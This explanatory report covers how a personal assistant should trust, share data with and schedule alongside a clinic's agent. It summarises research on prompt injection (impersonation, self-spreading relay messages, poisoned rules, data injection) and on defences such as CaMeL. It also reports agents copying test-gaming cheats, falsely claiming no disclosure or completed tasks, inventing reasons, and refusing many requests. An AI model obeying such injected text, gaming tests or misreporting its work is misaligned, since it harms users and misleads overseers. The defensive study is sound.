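Ana's assistant has to decide how far to trust the clinic's agent, just as the clinic has to decide whether to admit the assistant. When an offer arrives from "Example Clinic Bookings", the assistant needs to know who sent it, whom the sender represents and whether the sender will do what it says.

A valid signature is enough to answer only the first two questions. The clinic's agent can prove its identity and authority with credentials like those of Ana's assistant. But the clinic could still give Thursday at 17:00 to another patient, and if an attacker took control of its agent, the signatures would still be genuine. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) point out that a signed record doesn't prove that an action happened. The signature does commit the signer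 to the record's accuracy, which would help Ana in a dispute.

A name without a signature is much weaker evidence. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave six agents email accounts, memory and broad control of their own machines, and twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to break them. One researcher changed a chat display name to match that of an agent's owner. In the existing channel, the agent checked the researcher's permanent user ID and refused to obey. In a new private channel, it accepted the name, deleted its memory files and gave the researcher administrative access. Ana's assistant should therefore check the clinic's key in every new conversation.

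### Grounds for trust

The assistant can look for evidence that the clinic will keep its word, or arrange the deal so that less depends on whether the clinic does.

| Ground for trust | How a counterpart can game it | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Its description of itself | Lying | Almost nothing, so it proves little |
| A third party's certificate | Behaving well only during the inspection | Fees and delay, which are hardest on small clinics |
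| Reputation | Inventing customers or buying ratings | Years of good service, and some of the raters' privacy |
| A deposit that it can lose | Disputing the breach | Money tied up, and someone to judge disputes |
| Limits on the possible damage | Asking for exceptions | Some deals that would have gone well |

Agents can make their claims about themselves more convincing by vouching for one another. Microsoft Research's *Red-teaming a network of agents* (2026) describes tests on an internal platform where more than 100 agents, each acting for a person, exchanged messages, traded and voted on one another's posts. An attacker registered three agents with official-sounding names. Each told victims about the same invented audit and named the other two as auditors who could confirm it. Many victims complied, and some disclosed details of their private conversations. Others refused, and one replied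 that "a chorus is not a credential". Confirmation from a third party is useful only if the agent being checked didn't choose that party.

Certificates would be stronger evidence if a widely trusted organisation issued them. Reid and colleagues find that the technical standards are mature, but that no such organisation issues credentials to agents. They compare this with the web, where Let's Encrypt made secure connections nearly universal by issuing free certificates. Conduct is also harder to certify than identity, because an inspector can prove that an agent is able to deceive by finding one example, but can't prove by testing that it never will.

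Reputation is easy to fake where new identities are easy to create. In a *Sybil attack*, one party poses as many. Security researchers could link the more than 1.5 million agents on Moltbook, a social network for agents, to only about 17,000 people. A clinic could use accounts like these to praise itself. Reid and colleagues suggest tying each agent to a verified principal, so that fifty ratings from one person count once. This wouldn't stop a clinic from paying fifty real people for good ratings, and raters would lose some anonymity. A counterpart can also build a good reputation through honest small deals and then cheat on a large one.

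Bad ratings can be just as misleading. In another of Microsoft Research's tests, an attacker manipulated one agent into posting a false warning about another. The post drew 299 comments from 42 agents, and some of the agents invented supporting evidence. For Ana, a public register of licensed physiotherapists is probably more useful than any score, although it doesn't cover the clinic's software.

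A deposit can give even an unknown clinic a reason to keep its word. Suppose the clinic would gain *g* by breaking a promise, and would lose the deposit *D* if Ana could prove the breach, which she can do with probability *q*. Breaking the promise doesn't pay if

q · D > g

If another patient offers $95 for Ana's $75 appointment, *g* is $20. If Ana could prove the breach half the time, the deposit would have to be more than $40, which is a lot to tie up for one session. A clinic could use one deposit for all its patients, but then it might profit by breaking many promises at once.

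Limits reduce the amount of trust that Ana needs in the first place. She values the session at $90 and pays $75, so she gains *V* = $15 if it goes ahead. If it doesn't, she loses *L*. The booking is worth making if the probability *p* that the clinic keeps its word satisfies

p · V > (1 − p) · L, which is the same as p > L / (V + L)

Suppose a wasted trip costs her $15. If she has also paid a nonrefundable $75 in advance, *L* is $90, and she needs to be at least 86% sure of the clinic. If she pays at the visit, *L* is $15 and 50% is enough. The clinic then takes the risk that she won't come, so it may ask her for a deposit.

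### Prompt injection

Even an honest clinic can send a dangerous message, because its agent may have copied text from a hacked web page or from another patient. Ordinary computers can defend against data disguised as instructions by keeping code in memory that outsiders can't write to and data in memory that the machine won't execute, as *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) explains.

A language model has no built-in division between instructions and data. Its prompt contains both the user's task and the emails and web pages that the agent reads, as *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) describes, and the model processes all of it as text. Developers can label some of the text as data and train the model to ignore instructions there. This training makes the model less likely to follow those instructions, but a cleverly written message can still get it to do so. *Agent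 Security is a Systems Problem* describes separating instructions from data as an open problem and leaves open whether it is possible.

The assistant can't ignore every request in a message from the clinic, because Ana would want to know about some of them, such as "Please arrive ten minutes early." "Please send all her medical letters" has the same form, and only the context shows that it is unreasonable. Calendar invitations are also risky, because many calendars accept them from strangers and the assistant may read an invitation's title and notes while looking for a free afternoon.

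Attacks on the newest models rarely succeed. VentureBeat reports that attacks on Anthropic's browser agent running Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded 31.5% of the time without extra safeguards and 0.5% with them. The Decoder reports that a later model, Opus 5, resisted every attack in 129 browser scenarios. In a more general test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers given 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5 and 5.5% against Opus 4.8.

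A low rate is less reassuring if the attacker can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 0.5% chance, the probability that at least one of 100 attempts succeeded would be

1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰ ≈ 39%

Real attempts aren't independent. A model that resists one message will probably resist a close copy, but a skilled attacker learns from failures. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* cites research in which attacks adapted to twelve recent defences got past all of them. Constantin's *AI agent security* (2026) reports that four research teams broke AI agents in four different ways within ten days in July 2026. Training on more examples of attacks can make agents easier to hijack, according to research described in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026), which also warns that a large collection of attacks may contain the same one many times. OpenAI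 conceded in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

### Separating the planner from the reader

Designers can also limit what a successful injection achieves, most simply by giving the agent fewer tools. *Taming AI Agents with seL4* (2026) tests this on banking and chat tasks from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which the data an agent reads contains an attacker's instructions. Attacks on GPT-4o mini, a small older model, succeeded 46–49% of the time when every tool was available and 6–7% of the time when the agent had only the tools each task needed. However, the experimenters took the list of necessary tools from the benchmark's solutions, and no such list exists for Ana's errands.

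CaMeL, a design from 2025, divides the work between two models. The *planner* sees Ana's request but no outside text, and writes a short program. The *reader* sees outside text but can't use any tools. For Ana, the planner might write this:

```python
reply = clinic.ask("Which physiotherapy sessions are free, and at what price?")
offers = reader.extract(reply, fields=["start", "price_cents"])
suitable = [o for o in offers if within_limits(o)]
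if suitable:
    clinic.book(cheapest(suitable))
else:
    tell_user("No suitable session")
```

The planner finishes the program before the clinic replies. Ordinary code then runs it, tracks where each value came from and can block a call that would send private data to the wrong recipient. If the reply contains an instruction to forward Ana's emails, the reader might try to follow it, but the reader has no email tool and the program has no line that sends email. Because the protection is outside the model, it also works with models whose internals the designer can't inspect, as *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) notes.

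The clinic's reply can still influence which branch the program takes, and it can contain false information. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) reports that planted instructions almost never worked in its tests, but planted false data succeeded 49.1% of the time without extra defences and 23–25% of the time with the main versions of CaMeL. The assistant therefore still needs the clinic's signed bill to check the price.

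Another weakness appears when agents give each other work. If Ana's assistant copies the clinic's reply into a request to her scheduling agent, the scheduling agent's planner will treat the whole request as trusted. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) showed in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* that this can happen even when every agent uses CaMeL. They asked a group of agents to summarise job applications and send the summary to a colleague. An instruction hidden in a database passed through two agents harmlessly, but the third received it as part of its task, so it also emailed the applicants' details to an outsider.

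Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and outside data through separate channels, and the receiving planner never sees the data. They tested it with 949 attack cases per model:

| Model | Attacks that succeeded without CaMeL | With CaMeL in each agent | With multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
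| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 12.9% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

The protection makes agents less useful. On a separate set of 112 professional tasks, CaMeL lowered the success rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models. Multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 3.2 points on average, but by less than one point for the strongest two. The protection isn't worth this loss if the table shows the whole risk, since GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without it. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that the table may understate the risk, because the benchmark lacks stronger attacks that adapt to the model.

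This drawback arises partly because the planner has to write code for a reply it hasn't seen. That works for a list of appointments but less well for bargaining, where each message depends on the last. *Twin Agent* (2026) proposes a compromise in which the part that reads outside text can send short hints to the part with authority after a detector screens them. Its security depends on attackers rarely finding a short injection that gets past both the detector and a frontier model. That seems plausible now, but it is weaker protection than CaMeL's guarantee that outside text can't add steps to the plan.

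The full separation makes sense for anything that spends Ana's money or sends her private data. A more flexible agent could discuss which physiotherapist treats knees, as long as it had no access to her email or card.

### Misconduct that spreads between agents

An agent that obeys a malicious message may also pass it on. In one Microsoft Research test, an attacker sent a single message to one agent in a group of six. The message described a relay game in which each agent should send back its principal's private wallet data and forward the instructions to another agent. All six did so. The message went on circulating for more than twelve minutes and used over 100 model calls, which the victims' principals paid for. It stopped only when the agents reached their activity limits.

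Microsoft later contrasted this with an earlier simulated marketplace, where Claude Sonnet 4.5 was nearly immune to prompt injection. The network test used OpenAI models, so part of the difference may come from the models.

In a further test, the attacker reached the victim only through a second agent, which it told to act as the victim's "onboarding buddy" and report back. That agent wrote its own friendly questions, and within five messages the victim had disclosed its principal's medical schedule, pharmacy and emergency contact. Ana's assistant could receive a similar request from an agent it knows, with a valid signature and no trace of the attacker.

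Harmful rules can spread in the same way. In Shapira and colleagues' study, a researcher persuaded an agent to help write a "constitution" for a chat server and to keep a link to it in memory. The researcher, who could still edit the document, later added rules that led the agent to remove people from the server and try to shut down other agents. The agent also shared the link with other agents without being asked. A signature on the original version would have revealed the edits.

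Agents can also spread warnings. Two agents in the same study agreed on a safety policy after one pointed out that a researcher was manipulating the other. On Microsoft's platform, one agent's post about privacy became popular, and other agents repeated its language when they refused attacks that had worked before. Both studies were designed to find failures, so they show what can happen but not how often it would happen to ordinary users.

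In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) measured how often agents copy misconduct when nobody attacks them. In 17 experiments, 20,111 agents worked on programming problems that each had one faulty test, which correct code failed. An agent could report the fault or cheat, against its instructions, by writing code that passed the faulty test. Only 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone. In teams with a shared record of earlier work, 94% of agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat also cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

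Rejecting the cheat had a limited effect. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that saw them in the record still cheated. Vaid suggests that agents treat an accepted cheat as permission, and that any visible cheat also shows them a method that works. Removing the cheat from the record would remove both the permission and the method.

Vaid also built twelve networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the work of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. After three rounds, the cheating rate was 12% with warnings from honest agents and 30% without them. In the smaller teams, though, 82% of agents still cheated after a warning if the record already showed the cheat as accepted.

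Models differed greatly. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. It was the only Anthropic model in the experiments, and Vaid cites another study in which Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5, so the result doesn't show that one company's models are always safer.

It isn't clear how far these results apply to booking appointments, since every task was a programming problem and in most experiments Vaid planted the first cheat. But assistants could plausibly learn bad habits from shared notes, for example by reading that holding places at five clinics and cancelling four had worked for someone else. Ana's assistant should probably start each errand with a clean context. On a new problem in the same conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated, compared with 32% of those that hadn't. When a fresh agent took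 over with only written notes, the figures were 39% and 32%.

### Checks before dealing with the clinic's agent

Reid and colleagues' advice depends on whether one organisation controls all the agents, several organisations have agreed on rules, or there is no common authority. Ana's booking falls into the last case unless the clinic and her assistant's provider have both accepted rules that someone enforces. When there is no common authority, Reid and colleagues recommend assuming that any counterpart may be hostile, however cooperative it seems. Agents are poor judges of deceit. In a benchmark based on the party game Werewolf, the deceivers won 70% of the games, although the game is roughly even for competent human players.

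The assistant's provider can apply several of the report's controls by itself. It can restrict the tools for each errand, keep each counterpart's messages in a separate context, and cap how much the assistant does or spends. Other controls depend on organisations that it doesn't control, such as shared logs that reveal tampering and a period in which either side can cancel. For Ana's booking, the assistant could make these checks:

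1. Get the clinic's web address from Ana, her doctor's letter or a public register. A link in an unexpected message is not good enough.
2. Check that the agent's key belongs to the clinic, and that the clinic has authorised the agent to take bookings.
3. If Ana has never used the clinic, look for its physiotherapists in the licensing register. Give anonymous ratings little weight.
4. Set the largest acceptable loss. Ana could agree to pay at the visit, up to $90, and keep her email out of this errand.
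5. Pass the clinic's replies through a reader that returns only the time, price and type of session. Show Ana any other request or link before acting on it.
6. Before accepting, exchange the terms in a fixed format and have the clinic's agent sign them. The format should include the length of the session, because the two agents may mean different things by "one session".

After booking, the assistant should look up the appointment in the clinic's own system, because agents in Shapira and colleagues' study sometimes reported finishing tasks they hadn't finished.

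If the second check fails because the key belongs to someone else, the assistant should stop and tell Ana. If the clinic has no key, it may just be too small to have one. The assistant could still compare its published prices and give Ana the phone number from the licensing register so she can book the session herself.

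## Deciding what to reveal to another agent

If the clinic's agent passes these checks, Ana's assistant still has to decide what to tell it. The clinic needs some facts about her to book a session, but sharing others would embarrass her or cost her money.

Whether a fact is safe to share depends on who receives it, so an agent can't simply divide facts into secret and public. Ana would tell a physiotherapist about the torn cartilage in her knee but might not tell her employer. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum developed this idea into a theory called *contextual integrity*, in which sharing information is proper when it fits the norms of the setting where someone first gave it. The theory describes each flow of information by five parameters, which *PrivacyFlow* (Staab, Wollschläger and colleagues, 2026) lists as the sender, the recipient, the subject (the person the information is about),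 the type of information, and the condition under which the sender passes it on. Changing any one of them can make a proper flow improper.

| | Free hours | Diagnosis | Maximum price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sender | Ana's assistant | Ana's assistant | Ana's assistant |
| Proper recipient | The clinic's agent | The physiotherapist | Ana's digital wallet |
| Subject | Ana, and anyone her calendar mentions | Ana | Ana |
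| Type | Times, without reasons | Medical | Financial |
| Condition | Only for booking this session | Only for treatment, in confidence | Only for checking payments |
| Improper flow | Saying whom she is meeting at 15:00 | Sending the whole referral letter to five clinics to compare prices | Telling the clinic's agent during the bargaining |

The recipient matters most for the price Ana will pay, because her wallet needs this information but the clinic's agent could exploit it. Her assistant can reveal the diagnosis in stages, telling the booking agent only that the problem is a knee and leaving the physiotherapist to learn the rest at the visit. Her free hours are the least sensitive of the three, although each slot she accepts or rejects reveals a little of her calendar. Researchers can measure this loss of privacy.

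### How often assistants reveal too much

*Capable but Careless* (Goel and Gurevych, 2026) tested 15 computer-using agents on AgentCIBench, a benchmark of 117 everyday requests, such as sending a colleague an update. The agent sees the contents of six simulated apps, including a calendar, a messenger and a to-do list, and writes a message or calendar entry. It has to include some of this information and withhold some. Nobody tries to trick the agent, so any leaks happen without injected instructions designed to steal data.

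Twelve of the 15 agents leaked at least one forbidden item in more than half of the scenarios, and the average leak rate was 67.9%. Agents that were good at the task weren't necessarily careful about what they revealed. Gemini 3.1 Pro included everything required in 96.6% of scenarios but leaked in 98.3%, while Claude Opus 4.7 included everything required in 81.2% and leaked in 13.7%. GPT-5.4 leaked in only 18.8%, partly because it refused 41.9% of the requests.

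These rates probably overstate what Ana would experience. The researchers searched for scenarios that made other models leak, and the companies have since released newer models. The large differences between agents are more informative than the average.

A booking also takes more than one message, and an agent may leak more as the conversation goes on. In *Loose Lips*, Sharma, Hussain and colleagues (2026) measured leakage in multi-round conversations between two agents. They built 4,410 cases, each with a purpose such as negotiating with a landlord, and gave each agent a profile of its user with about 147 personal facts. Qwen3-4B-Thinking, a small open model, revealed about 1.6% of the facts it should have withheld in one-round conversations and 4.9% in six-round ones. Llama 3.1 8B stayed below 1%, but it also shared fewer of the facts that the task required.

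Almost every model leaked most in the first or second round and less in each later one. A designer who can check only some messages should therefore start with the first. Telling the agents that finishing the task was of the utmost importance raised leakage by 39% on average, which is a reason to keep such wording out of an assistant's standing instructions.

### Copying, vague requests and the wrong audience

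Some leaks happen because private information is next to the information the agent needs. In Ana's referral letter, her medication may be listed one line below the word "knee". Claude Opus 4.7 leaked in 33.3% of the AgentCIBench scenarios of this kind, compared with 9.3% of those with a vague request and 12.5% of those where what to share depended on the recipient.

*PiSAs*, by Gupta, Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues (2026), suggests that models are good at leaving out facts unrelated to the task. The benchmark has 265 workplace scenarios in which several people share agents. With access to everyone's data, GPT-5.6 Sol included only 0.2% of unrelated personal facts in the notes it gathered for a decision. But it included 42.9% of the facts that merely looked relevant and 35.7% of the private details attached to a fact it needed. For example, a scheduler needs to know that someone is unavailable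 from 10:00 to 11:00, but not that the reason is a medical appointment.

Vague requests cause leaks because the agent has to guess how much to include. In one AgentCIBench run, the user said that Nora wanted a status update and asked the agent to send her a quick message with what was left on the to-do list. Claude Opus 4.7 sent Nora all twelve items, including the vet and the dry-cleaner. If Ana says "tell the clinic about my knee", her assistant could similarly send three years of medical history.

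An agent can also write something suitable for one reader but put it where another can see it. In a pilot study by Staab and colleagues, an OpenClaw agent had to schedule a meeting to dismiss an employee, and it revealed a covert investigation to that employee. This mistake is easy to make in calendar invitations because everyone invited can read the description.

An assistant shared by several people can also reveal one user's information to another. Gupta and colleagues found that giving agents a shared memory alongside their private ones increased the proportion of hidden facts that reached the wrong user from 15–28% to 36–50%, depending on the privacy instructions. If Ana and her partner shared an assistant, a note about her diagnosis could surface when her partner asked about the week's appointments.

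Agents that serve the same person can also leak private information to each other. Wang and Jiang (2026) built AgentSocialBench, a set of more than 300 scenarios in social networks where each user has a team of agents for health, money, friends and so on. Without privacy instructions, eight models revealed or hinted at 40–67% of the private items when one user's agents worked together, but only 14–29% when different users' agents did. This is possibly because a health agent has no obvious reason to withhold information from a social agent that serves the same person, even though the social agent may be writing to a group chat.

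### Secrets that the counterpart can infer

Leaving a fact out of a message doesn't always keep it private. Suppose the clinic's agent asks whether $100 would be too much, and Ana's assistant truthfully answers yes. The clinic's agent then asks about $85, and the assistant declines to answer. The clinic's agent can infer from the refusal that Ana would probably pay $85. To avoid this, the assistant should decline both questions in the same words.

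Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *AgentTell*, give a general test for this kind of leak. A counterpart can learn something about a secret from an agent's behaviour if

P(o | s, v) ≠ P(o | s′, v)

Here *o* is what the counterpart observes, *s* and *s′* are two possible values of the secret, and *v* is everything else the counterpart knows. If the two probabilities are equal for every observation and every pair of values, the behaviour reveals nothing about the secret.

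In one experiment, agents read a private fact on one website and then did a task on another. The second site offered options for particular kinds of user and a general option that worked equally well. Although the user had told the agents not to reveal personal details to any website, they chose the option that matched the secret in 61.1% of 7,630 sessions. Agents that hadn't seen the secret chose the general option 87.2% of the time. In about a third of the leaking sessions, the agent then told the user that it had disclosed nothing. Ana's assistant could make the same mistake by choosing "knee rehabilitation after surgery" from a clinic's menu when "first appointment" would do.

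The existence of a secret can be sensitive too. In Shapira and colleagues' study, an agent withheld the content of a secret but revealed that there was one. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?*, a 2026 benchmark, includes a used-car seller who forbids the agent to reveal the minimum price or that one exists. The buyer opens by asking for the lowest price the seller would take.

A maximum price is especially hard to hide. In *When Agents Shop for You*, Alavi and Nozari (2026) had one model buy headphones for imaginary customers and another estimate each customer's maximum from the conversation. When the buying agent had only a description of the customer, such as a consultant who often takes long flights, the estimate rose by $1.00 for every dollar increase in the intended maximum. When the agent was given the maximum itself and told to keep it confidential, the estimate rose by only $0.21. Removing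 mentions of the customer's job and lifestyle from the conversations barely helped, because the agent's questions and preferences still reflected the customer's means. Ana may therefore be better off giving her assistant a $90 limit than describing her salary.

An agent's offers can also reveal its limit. In *Behavioral Privacy Leakage in Agentic Negotiation*, Rani (2026) simulated 3,000 negotiations in which an agent moved predictably towards its limit. Programs trained on these kinds of negotiations could estimate the limit to within 5% of the price range about 82% of the time. Adding random noise to the offers reduced this to 33–40%, but it also reduced the share of negotiations that ended in a deal from 97.0% to 90.4%. The main test may overstate the protection because the programs had trained only on the predictable offers.

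An agent that mustn't give its real reason may invent a false one. *Trilemma* (Taraz, Kumar and Abdelnabi, 2026) simulated four colleagues whose agents divide up work. Two privately refuse to work with a third, who has harassed them, and another agent keeps asking for reasons. Of 135 agents that tried to avoid the pairing, 107 gave a false or misleading reason. Stricter confidentiality instructions reduced the share of agents that revealed the preference from 71% to 1%, but the share that deceived nobody also fell, from 38% to 21%. Adding "never lie" to the strictest instructions didn't reduce the false claims.

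Honesty has a drawback in the scenario, because declining to explain usually leaves the work unassigned. Ana's assistant can decline more easily, since a clinic can book a session without knowing why she prefers Thursday. Its maker could give it a standard reply, such as "Ana has asked me not to discuss that", and tell it to use that reply for every question on certain topics, even those it could safely answer.

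### Sharing less, filtering and simulating

The simplest remedy is *data minimisation*, which means giving the assistant only the data the task needs. Before the assistant contacts the clinic, ordinary code could copy three free slots and the words "knee physiotherapy" into a fresh context and leave out the rest of Ana's calendar and the referral letter. The assistant can't leak data that isn't in its context. But someone has to decide in advance what the task needs, and the assistant may have to request more data if the clinic asks an unexpected question.

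A second remedy is to have another model read each outgoing message and remove whatever shouldn't be shared. The filter that Goel and Gurevych tested didn't know the task, so it removed so much that most messages became useless. Gupta and colleagues had somewhat better results with two specialised filters, which reduced the share of inappropriate facts from 25% to 6% but also reduced the share of necessary facts from 97% to 75–78%.

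Goel and Gurevych had the agent name the recipient, and what would be appropriate for that recipient, before it wrote, which reduced leaks and helped the agent include what the task required. A general instruction to protect privacy had much less effect in Staab and colleagues' tests, changing the share of steps without a leak by at most 3.2 percentage points. The two groups used different benchmarks, but asking the agent a concrete question about the recipient probably helps more than reminding it to protect privacy.

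Giving an agent vague phrases to use in place of private facts can backfire. When Wang and Jiang supplied phrases such as "has some health considerations", the agents stated fewer secrets outright but began to hint at topics they would otherwise not have mentioned. Wang and Jiang call this the "abstraction paradox". Leaving the reason out avoids such hints, so "Ana isn't free at 15:00" is better than "Ana isn't free at 15:00 for health reasons".

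PrivacyFlow, the method that Staab and colleagues propose, also considers what the recipient could work out:

1. The planning model rates how sensitive the relevant information is and looks for moves between settings, such as from a medical letter to a calendar invitation.
2. It plans the task and lists each piece of information it would send, where it came from, whom it concerns and what the recipient already knows.
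3. It simulates what each recipient could infer by combining the new information with the old.
4. It compares every flow, including the inferences, with the norms of the original setting.
5. It approves the plan, blocks it, asks the user or revises it. A revision can leave a fact out, make it less precise or mask it.

Suppose Ana's assistant plans to ask whether the clinic's $88 extended session is available. The message doesn't mention her limit, but in step 3 the assistant should notice that the clinic's agent could infer she is willing to pay $88. The assistant could ask for the full price list instead.

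The table compares the measured effects. Each row should be read by itself, because the tests count leaks and completed tasks differently.

| Remedy | Leakage | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Each agent sees only its own user's data (Gupta and colleagues, average of eight models) | 37% → 19% of inappropriate facts | 72% → 53% |
| A separate model filters outgoing messages (Goel and Gurevych) | 38% → 10% of scenarios | 63% → 23% |
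| The agent first names the recipient and what is appropriate (Goel and Gurevych) | 52% → 16% of answered requests | 63% → 86% |
| PrivacyFlow with Gemini 3.8 Flash | 10.5% → 5.0% of steps | 97% → 94% |
| PrivacyFlow with DeepSeek V3.2 | 30.5% → 6.0% of steps | 90% → 72% |

PrivacyFlow took 3.9 times as long and used 2.9 times as much text with Gemini 3.8 Flash. It consulted the user in 3.1% of steps with Gemini 3.8 Flash and in 89.4% with GPT-5.4. The method doesn't force the agent to follow the approved plan. For Ana, a small set of data and a question about the recipient seem worth using for every message, while the full simulation makes more sense for messages about her health or budget.

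Developers can also train a model to withhold information that a counterpart could exploit. In *Loyal Agents* (separate from the Stanford project of that name), Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) used such training to reduce leakage in single exchanges by 31–44 percentage points in 8-billion-parameter models. Withholding information is harder when a counterpart, such as a clinic, can ask several questions in a row.

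### Whose norms the assistant should follow

All of these tests depend on somebody deciding which disclosures are improper, and people disagree about that. One patient would tell a clinic's booking agent about an operation to get the right specialist, while another would tell only the physiotherapist. Goel and Gurevych say that their labels may not suit every culture, organisation or user. The people who checked the PiSAs labels for Gupta and colleagues agreed on whether a fact was appropriate for the task in 86.5% of cases and on who should see it in 80.6%. Some of the measured leaks therefore probably reflect differences of opinion, but this can't explain why one agent leaks seven times as often as another under the same labels.

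Sharma and colleagues dealt with the disagreement by having GPT-5 judge each disclosure from three points of view, ranging from very protective of privacy to unconcerned about it. They then took a weighted average of the judgments. That is a reasonable way to compare models, but an assistant serves one person, and Ana's views on privacy may be far from the average.

A fixed list of secrets would not solve this. A list that included all health information would stop the assistant from booking physiotherapy, while a list that left it out would let the assistant send the whole referral letter. Lists work best for passwords, card numbers and similar details, which almost never belong in a message to a counterpart. But *AgentCIScope* (2026) found that agents already protect explicit identifiers far better than contextual information such as personal preferences, so a list would help least with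 the kind of information agents protect less well.

It seems better to let Ana set rules that name a recipient and a purpose, such as "physiotherapists may know about my knee, but not about my medication". Models may follow such rules well. In AgentSocialBench, they complied almost perfectly with rules that depended on how close two people were. Where Ana has given no rule, the assistant should start by sharing less, because it can share more if the clinic asks but can't take back a diagnosis it has already shared.

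The assistant shouldn't rely only on Ana's preferences when deciding what to reveal, because some of the information in her accounts is about other people. If her calendar says that she is helping a friend move out after a divorce, the assistant should tell the clinic only that she is busy, even if Ana doesn't mind who knows.

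## Agreeing on a time between private calendars

Ana's assistant and the clinic's agent can each see only one calendar, and they need a slot that works in both. The two sides mostly want the same thing, because neither gains if they fail to find a time. Microsoft's *SocialReasoning-Bench* includes a more competitive version, closer to bargaining, in which an assistant defends its user's preferred times against another agent. Scheduling is difficult even when the agents cooperate, because the best slot depends on facts that each side would rather keep private.

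### Scheduling as a constraint problem

Computer scientists treat scheduling across private calendars as a *distributed constraint problem*, in which several agents make choices that must satisfy a set of rules that no single agent can fully see. *Bumping Strategies for the Multiagent Agreement Problem* (Modi and Veloso, 2005) defines a version for calendars. Each agent has a private rule that its user can't attend two meetings at once, and all the agents share a rule that a meeting must be in the same slot on every attendee's calendar. New meetings keep arriving, so the agents must fit each one into calendars that are already partly full. A central scheduler with access to every calendar would make this much easier, but everyone would have to trust whoever ran it.

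A slot with something in it may still be usable, because people can move things. An assistant can therefore give each slot a cost, which is 0 if the slot is free and higher if the existing event is harder to move. It marks the slot as blocked if the event can't move at all. If cᵢ(t) is the cost of slot *t* to person *i*, the agents are looking for the slot with the lowest total

C(t) = c₁(t) + c₂(t) + … + cₙ(t)

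among the slots that nobody has blocked. Suppose the clinic is considering four afternoons for Ana, all at 17:00:

| Slot | Ana's cost | Therapist's cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Tuesday | Blocked | 0 | Impossible |
| 2. Wednesday | 3 (dinner with a friend) | 0 | 3 |
| 3. Thursday | 1 (shopping) | 1 (paperwork) | 2 |
| 4. Friday | 0 | Blocked | Impossible |

Thursday is the best choice, although neither Ana nor the therapist is free then. This assumes that an inconvenience rating of 1 means the same for both. If Ana's assistant rated a trip to the shops as 3, the total for Thursday would be 4, and the agents would choose Wednesday instead.

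### Three protocols

*CalBench* (Zou, Yao and colleagues, May 2026), a scheduling benchmark, compares language models with three older protocols that need no language model. In each protocol, one agent, the *initiator*, runs the search and announces the result. In this example, the initiator is the clinic's agent.

**Full costs (IMAP).** The initiator asks the other agents for their cost for every slot, adds its own costs and picks the slot with the lowest total. Ana's assistant replies "blocked, 3, 1, 0", and the clinic's agent chooses Thursday. Crawford and Veloso's *Opportunities for Learning in Multi-Agent Meeting Scheduling* describes an earlier design, the "open negotiator", which similarly sends all of its user's free slots.

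In **SD-MAP**, the initiator proposes one slot at a time, in calendar order, and the other agents answer only yes or no. The initiator stops at the first slot everyone accepts. The clinic's agent proposes Tuesday, and Ana's assistant says no. It then proposes Wednesday, and Ana's assistant says yes because she could move the dinner. The search ends there with a total cost of 3, because a "yes" doesn't distinguish a free afternoon from an inconvenient one.

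SD-MAP also needs a rule for moving meetings that involve other people. Modi and Veloso tested four such rules on 32 simulated assistants whose calendars were between 30% and 90% full. The assistants had to add a four-person meeting to a week of 50 slots:

| When to move an existing meeting | Runs that failed |
|---|---|
| Always | Most, including 384 of 500 that ran out of time |
| Never | About half |
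| If it has fewer participants than the new one | 28% |
| If it looks easier to reschedule than the new one | 2% |

Always moving the old meeting fails because that meeting then displaces another, and so on. The most successful rule estimates the chance that a random slot is free for everyone in a meeting. For two people whose calendars are 90% and 40% full, that chance is 0.1 × 0.6 = 6%, so their meeting is a bad one to move. But this rule requires the agents to know how busy everyone is, which is private information. Zou and colleagues' version of SD-MAP treats everyone as equally hard to schedule, so it works like the rule that counts participants, which failed much more often than the most successful rule.

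**Scored offers (DSM).** *A Faithful Mechanism for Incremental Multi-Agent Agreement Problems* (Farhadi and Jennings, 2021) proposes a tunable protocol that falls between these two. The initiator offers several slots at once, and the other agents score them. If no slot works for everyone, the initiator offers more. If the clinic's agent offers two slots at a time, it starts with Tuesday and Wednesday, when the therapist is free, and the agents settle on Wednesday. If it offers three, the first offer includes Thursday, and the agents choose that instead, provided that the scores fall evenly as the costs rise.

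In Zou and colleagues' version, the initiator chooses the number of offers *L* that maximises

U(L) = p(L) · (v + w) − θ · c · L − β · (1 − p(L)), where p(L) = 1 − (1 − p)ᴸ

Here *p* is the estimated chance that any one offer works for everyone, *v* is how well the offers suit the initiator on average, and *w* is a bonus for reaching an agreement. Each offer has a privacy loss *c*, scaled by θ, and β is the penalty for needing another round. If *p* is 0.5, at least one of two offers works 75% of the time, and at least one of three works 87.5%. A designer who cares mainly about privacy raises θ, which leads to fewer offers.

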